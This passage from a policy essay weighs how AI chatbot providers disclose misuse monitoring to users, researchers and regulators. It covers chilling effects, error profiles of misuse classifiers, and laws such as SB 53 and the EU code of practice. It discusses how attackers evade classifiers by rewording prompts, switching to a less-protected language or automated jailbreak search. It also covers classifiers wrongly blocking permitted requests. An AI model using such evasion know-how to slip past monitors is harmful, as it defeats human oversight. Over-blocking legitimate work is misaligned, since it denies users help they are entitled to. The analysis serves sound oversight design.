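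But OpenAI's count of weekly users doesn't reflect which topics people avoid, because someone who stops asking about abortion but still asks for recipes is counted as before. Suppose that in October 2025 10% of users, or 80 million people, asked about their health in a given week. If the share fell to 8% by the following September, the number asking would still have risen to 96 million because the user base had grown, even though one in five of the people who would once have asked had stopped.

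Even a falling share would be ambiguous, because new users may want a chatbot for different things. OpenAI could get better evidence by comparing what existing users ask about before and after it changes its notices. It already estimates how many messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If that figure dropped among long-standing users in the week after news of a police report, OpenAI would have reason to worry, though some of those users might only have become more guarded in their wording.

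### Clear notices, vague notices and secrecy

A user can avoid asking permitted but sensitive questions because of something the monitor did, such as refusing her last question, because the provider told her about the monitoring, or because she doesn't know how much it covers. A provider could separate these causes by comparing how often otherwise similar groups of users ask such questions.

| Groups to compare | Cause that the difference measures |
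|---|---|
| No monitor, and a monitor that users don't know about | The monitor's own refusals and bans |
| The same monitor without a notice, and with a vague one | Being told |
| A vague notice, and one that states the limits | Not knowing the limits |

Studies of the June 2013 PRISM revelations don't separate the effect of learning that surveillance exists from the effect of not knowing what it involves. PRISM had been running for years, but people learned of it only that month, and they had little idea what the NSA read or what it did with the information.

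No study has directly tested the claim that precise rules reduce the chilling effect, but the interviews about reproductive health suggest that it is partly right. Women using similar chatbots guessed very differently about whether a question on abortion was risky. A precise notice would reassure those who overestimated the risk and worry those who underestimated it, so its overall effect depends on how the provider's real practice compares with what users imagine. A provider that never reports abortion questions to anyone on its own initiative should gain by saying so. However, it can't promise that no court will demand the chats, and admitting this in the notice will deter some people.

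That second kind of caution is not obviously a harm. Bradley Heppner lost any confidentiality in his chats with Claude, and a clearer warning might have kept him from writing them. A chilling effect is worst when it comes from a misunderstanding. Someone who understands who may read her chat and asks a doctor instead has used the notice as intended.

Secret monitoring would avoid a chilling effect only until it was exposed, and only among users who didn't already suspect it. Google's part in PRISM began in January 2009, according to the leaked slides, and Marthews and Tucker found the fall in searches after the leak in June 2013. Defenders of openness argue that people react more strongly to a leak than to an announcement because they also learn that someone deceived them. That is plausible, but the 2013 studies can't confirm it because nobody had announced PRISM to a comparable group of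 users.

Secret monitoring can deter fewer legitimate questions overall than announced monitoring, even if a leak deters more than an announcement would. Suppose an announced monitor deters 5% of permitted sensitive questions every year, and a secret one deters none until it leaks and 10% every year afterwards. The secret monitor will have deterred fewer questions in total until the end of the eighth year if the leak comes after four years, but only until the end of the second if it comes after one. An AI company with thousands of employees, contractors who read chats and lawsuits that expose its records should probably expect an early leak.

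The calculation also counts it as a benefit to users whenever secrecy about monitoring keeps them asking questions. Some of those users would not have asked if they had known that staff might read the chat. A woman who asks about an abortion without knowing this gets her answer, but she also leaves a record she would have chosen not to create.

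## Disclosing different things to different audiences

A provider can tell users, researchers and regulators different things about a monitor, rather than announcing everything or hiding it all. The law professors Ignacio Cofone, at Oxford, and Katherine Strandburg, at New York University, have developed this proposal most fully. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), they argue that the law should settle what a company discloses, to whom and when, and that a company which says disclosure would help people cheat should have to show that it would.

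### Four conditions for harmful gaming

The proposal builds on earlier work about when cheating is feasible. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, concluded that a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if it meets four conditions:

- The decision relies on a weak proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in that is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker wants to know.
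- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing those features costs people less than a better decision is worth to them.
- The change makes them look more deserving without making them more deserving.

Suppose an employer prefers tall people to stock its shelves. A woman who is 5'1" can't make herself taller when she learns this, so the disclosure fails the second condition, but it lets her argue that she may be better at stocking the lower shelves.

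For an extortionist, the signals a classifier uses to flag exploit requests meet all four conditions, since a prompt's wording is weak evidence of his intent and he can easily change it. He can't change who reviews the flags, how the provider tested the classifier or how many appeals succeed, so those facts fail the second condition. The danger of publishing the signals therefore doesn't justify withholding everything else.

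### Why a company's own claim is weak evidence

A company that explains how it judges people risks lawsuits, bad publicity and imitation by competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has separate interests and better information. A company might save money by using a poor classifier, then refuse to let anyone examine it on the grounds that people would game it. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg says she and Cofone felt that the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy.

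One of their examples is PredPol, a program that predicted crimes for American police departments. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments would complain if the program missed a crime, but not if it wrongly flagged one, and the people it wrongly flagged had no say.

A chatbot provider has a better incentive, since a customer it wrongly blocks can go to a competitor. That incentive is weaker for users who pay nothing, and weakest for police referrals, where the person harmed may not know the provider was involved.

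Whether a chatbot provider acts on the public's behalf is also debatable. Cofone and Strandburg extend the idea to private firms in employment, housing, education and credit because the law gives those firms duties to the public, such as a duty not to discriminate. Outside Europe, few laws give chatbot providers comparable duties towards the users they flag. But the conflict of interest exists whatever the provider's legal role, and it is reason enough to have someone else check the claim.

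### An error profile for a misuse classifier

Cofone and Strandburg want companies to begin by disclosing an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each type of mistake and how the mistakes fall across groups. A misuse classifier can flag a permitted request or miss a forbidden one. (Cofone and Strandburg name errors from the viewpoint of the person judged, so a false positive in the usual sense is a false negative in theirs.)

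Suppose a provider examines a month of programming requests in two languages. All the numbers are invented.

| | English | Portuguese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 900 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) | 1,900 (0.19%) |
| Forbidden requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |

People writing in Portuguese send a tenth of the permitted requests but receive more than half of the wrongful flags, even though the overall rates look respectable. About 94% of the flags on Portuguese requests are wrong, compared with 53% for English.

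Under the proposal, a gap like this creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the provider has to disclose more unless it can justify the gap. The provider might answer that it had few Portuguese examples to train on and that collecting more would be very expensive. A regulator could ask what the training data contained and what better data would cost. If the answers were poor, the regulator could ask for test results and eventually send an auditor to examine the classifier, but a provider with a good explanation would not reach that stage.

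The errors also help test the provider's claim about evasion. Cofone and Strandburg reason that a decision-maker who really feared gaming would have worked hard to stop undeserving people from getting through. The provider's fear is plausible in English, where it misses only 10% of forbidden requests. It would have more trouble explaining why its methods are too dangerous to publish when it misses 40% in Portuguese.

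The PredPol figures give the share of predictions that were wrong. When offences are rare, that share can be high even for a very accurate classifier. So a regulator should also check what share of permitted requests the classifier flags before concluding from its error profile that the provider was careless.

### Determined attackers and unknown error rates

Cofone and Strandburg write mostly about loan applicants, job candidates and defendants, who rarely attack the system that judges them. They argue that an accurate system is usually hard to game because people can't easily change what makes it accurate. Their exception is a hideout that only gang members use. Police who watch the door can identify members almost perfectly until the gang finds out and moves. A classifier that relies on wording has the same weakness, because an extortionist can change his wording without changing his intentions.

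In 2019 Cofone and Strandburg also expected complexity to protect many systems, since a cheat would have to change several features together. Boundary-point jailbreaking removes much of that protection, because it uses software to search for changes that work. They conceded that partial disclosure is harder for models that process raw, unlabelled data, but thought that such models rarely made decisions about individuals. Misuse classifiers now make such decisions using the raw text of whole conversations.

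For such cases, they propose keeping the details from the people being judged and showing them to an oversight body, which they compare to a magistrate deciding whether to issue a search warrant. They accept that a secret system which people could game is sometimes the best available. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold a classifier's signals from the public, but a poor one to withhold them from an auditor.

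A second objection is that nobody knows the true error rates, because successful offenders stay hidden. This is a much bigger problem for missed offences than for wrongful flags. The provider in the example could have reviewers re-examine a random 400 of its 2,770 flags to estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. But the 130 missed requests are scattered among nearly a million others, so reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests would come across only one or two, and a good disguise might fool them too. Planted test attacks show only how well the classifier catches attacks that the provider's own testers thought of.

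Cofone and Strandburg have three replies. First, a company that can't produce an error profile for an important system has already failed a minimum standard. Second, outsiders can still compare outcomes, such as the number of flags each group receives, without knowing which flags were correct. Third, a duty to publish gives companies a reason to collect the data. The first reply is fair for wrongful flags but too harsh for missed offences, where a careful provider might have only a rough estimate. That provider could publish the estimate and its method, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest.

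Published error rates might also guide attackers, because an extortionist can switch languages. He would learn from the table to write in Portuguese, where he would need two or three tries on average to evade detection instead of ten, if each try were independent. He could discover this by probing, but he might lose several accounts in the process. Cofone and Strandburg say that error profiles raise no legitimate concern about gaming, which is probably true in lending, where an applicant can't easily join the group that the lender treats most generously.

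The proposal does not address this problem but can accommodate it. A provider could publish the figures for wrongful flags in each language, which honest users need most, and give the figures for missed requests in each language only to a regulator until it has fixed the weakness. It could still publish the overall figure of 13%, because an attacker could not use it to work out which language to try.

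### Arrangements already in use

Several existing arrangements already separate audiences. They differ most in whether anyone outside the company checks that secrecy is necessary.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | What stays hidden | Who checks the need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees a safety framework and a reason for each redaction | The redacted passages | Nobody in advance |
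| EU code of practice | A regulator sees the full report; the public may see a summary | Details of safety measures, from the public | The regulator can compare the versions |
| Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers see data for an approved study | Data that would expose security weaknesses | A national regulator |
| Government testing | An institute sees prototypes and technical details | Most of those details, from the public | Nobody, if testing is voluntary |
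| Ban and appeal totals | Everyone sees the counts | Which bans were wrong | Usually nobody |
| Delayed notice | The affected person learns later | The action, for a limited time | A judge, for American wiretaps |
| Verified access | The provider learns who the user is | The classifier's signals | Only the provider |

### Redacted safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney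 general can seek civil penalties for breaches, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

This means readers know something is missing, and investigators can later ask to see it. But the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and an official would need some reason to question one that looks plausible.

The law also covers only part of what misuse monitors do. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Helping someone make a biological weapon can qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer's framework need not mention a classifier that flags an extortionist's request for an exploit.

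In the EU, a regulator sees much more than the public does. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to give the European Commission's AI Office their full report on a model by its release, though they sometimes get 15 more business days. They may redact only what national security law requires. The office can also ask for a detailed description of their safety measures. If the public needs information to assess or reduce the risks, the companies publish a summary, with details removed to protect those measures and sensitive commercial information.

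The European Commission says this part of the code is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

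California makes developers tell readers about their redactions but does not routinely send the full framework to an official. The AI Office gets the full report, but the code's rule on public summaries does not require companies to explain what they removed. A better law would require developers to tell readers about redactions and send the full document to the regulator, which would examine a sample of redactions each year.

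### Researchers and government testers

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for private data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society and the measures meant to reduce them. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the platform thinks access would expose serious security weaknesses or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request and must propose another way to supply the data. The regulator then decides.

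This is the best of the seven procedures for testing a claim of necessity, because an outsider rules on the objection quickly. By comparison, Danny Mekić waited two and a half years for a similar decision about his account. But these rules apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as very large.

Government institutes can learn even more. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart prototypes of its classifiers, details of their design and direct access to their scores, which would also be useful to an extortionist. The testers used the scores to find weaknesses, including one that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic therefore got much of the security benefit of openness without publishing anything an evader could use.

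The arrangement was voluntary, and finding a way past a classifier doesn't measure how often it flags innocent people. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have their own conflicts of interest, and advise paying attention to who funds auditors. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may likewise hesitate to criticise it in public.

### Totals, delayed notices and verified users

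Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, but not its error rates. It must have at least estimated its false positive rates, because it says which categories have the lowest ones.

Anthropic could estimate how many bans are wrongful by having new reviewers examine 1,000 bans chosen at random. If they found 30 mistakes, that would imply about 340,000 wrongful bans among the 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about eight times the 42,000 that Anthropic overturned. The estimate would not show evaders how to word a prompt to avoid detection.

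Delayed notice means informing different audiences at different times. American courts must normally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the tap ends, though a judge can postpone this for good cause. A provider that refers a user to the police could likewise tell the user after a fixed period, unless a judge agreed to a longer one.

A delay can also hinder probing. Valve, a video game company, often bans players days or weeks after detecting a cheating program, which makes it harder for the program's developers to work out how it was detected. A chatbot provider could also delay bans, though the offender could keep using the model in the meantime. Delaying notice of a fallback would be harder to justify, because an honest user needs to know at once that a weaker model wrote the answer.

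Verified access reduces false positives by having users disclose more about themselves, without requiring the company to publish its classifier's signals. Anthropic accepts applications from people doing defensive security work and from life sciences organisations. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's newest programming model, describes a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. Security researchers could also apply to an invitation-only programme for more capable or permissive models.

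But identity is only indirect evidence of intent, and a verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Access can also lag behind new models. Opus 5.5 is not yet available through Anthropic's security programme, so a verified penetration tester who wants fewer restrictions has to use Opus 5.

These schemes can also distribute errors less equally. Suppose 9,000 testers work for companies and 1,000 work alone, and a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of each group in a month, or 200 people in total. If verification protects every company tester and nobody else, the total falls by 90% to 20, but testers who work alone are still blocked as often as before. A provider could show whether this is happening by publishing how many applications it accepts and refuses from companies, universities and individuals.
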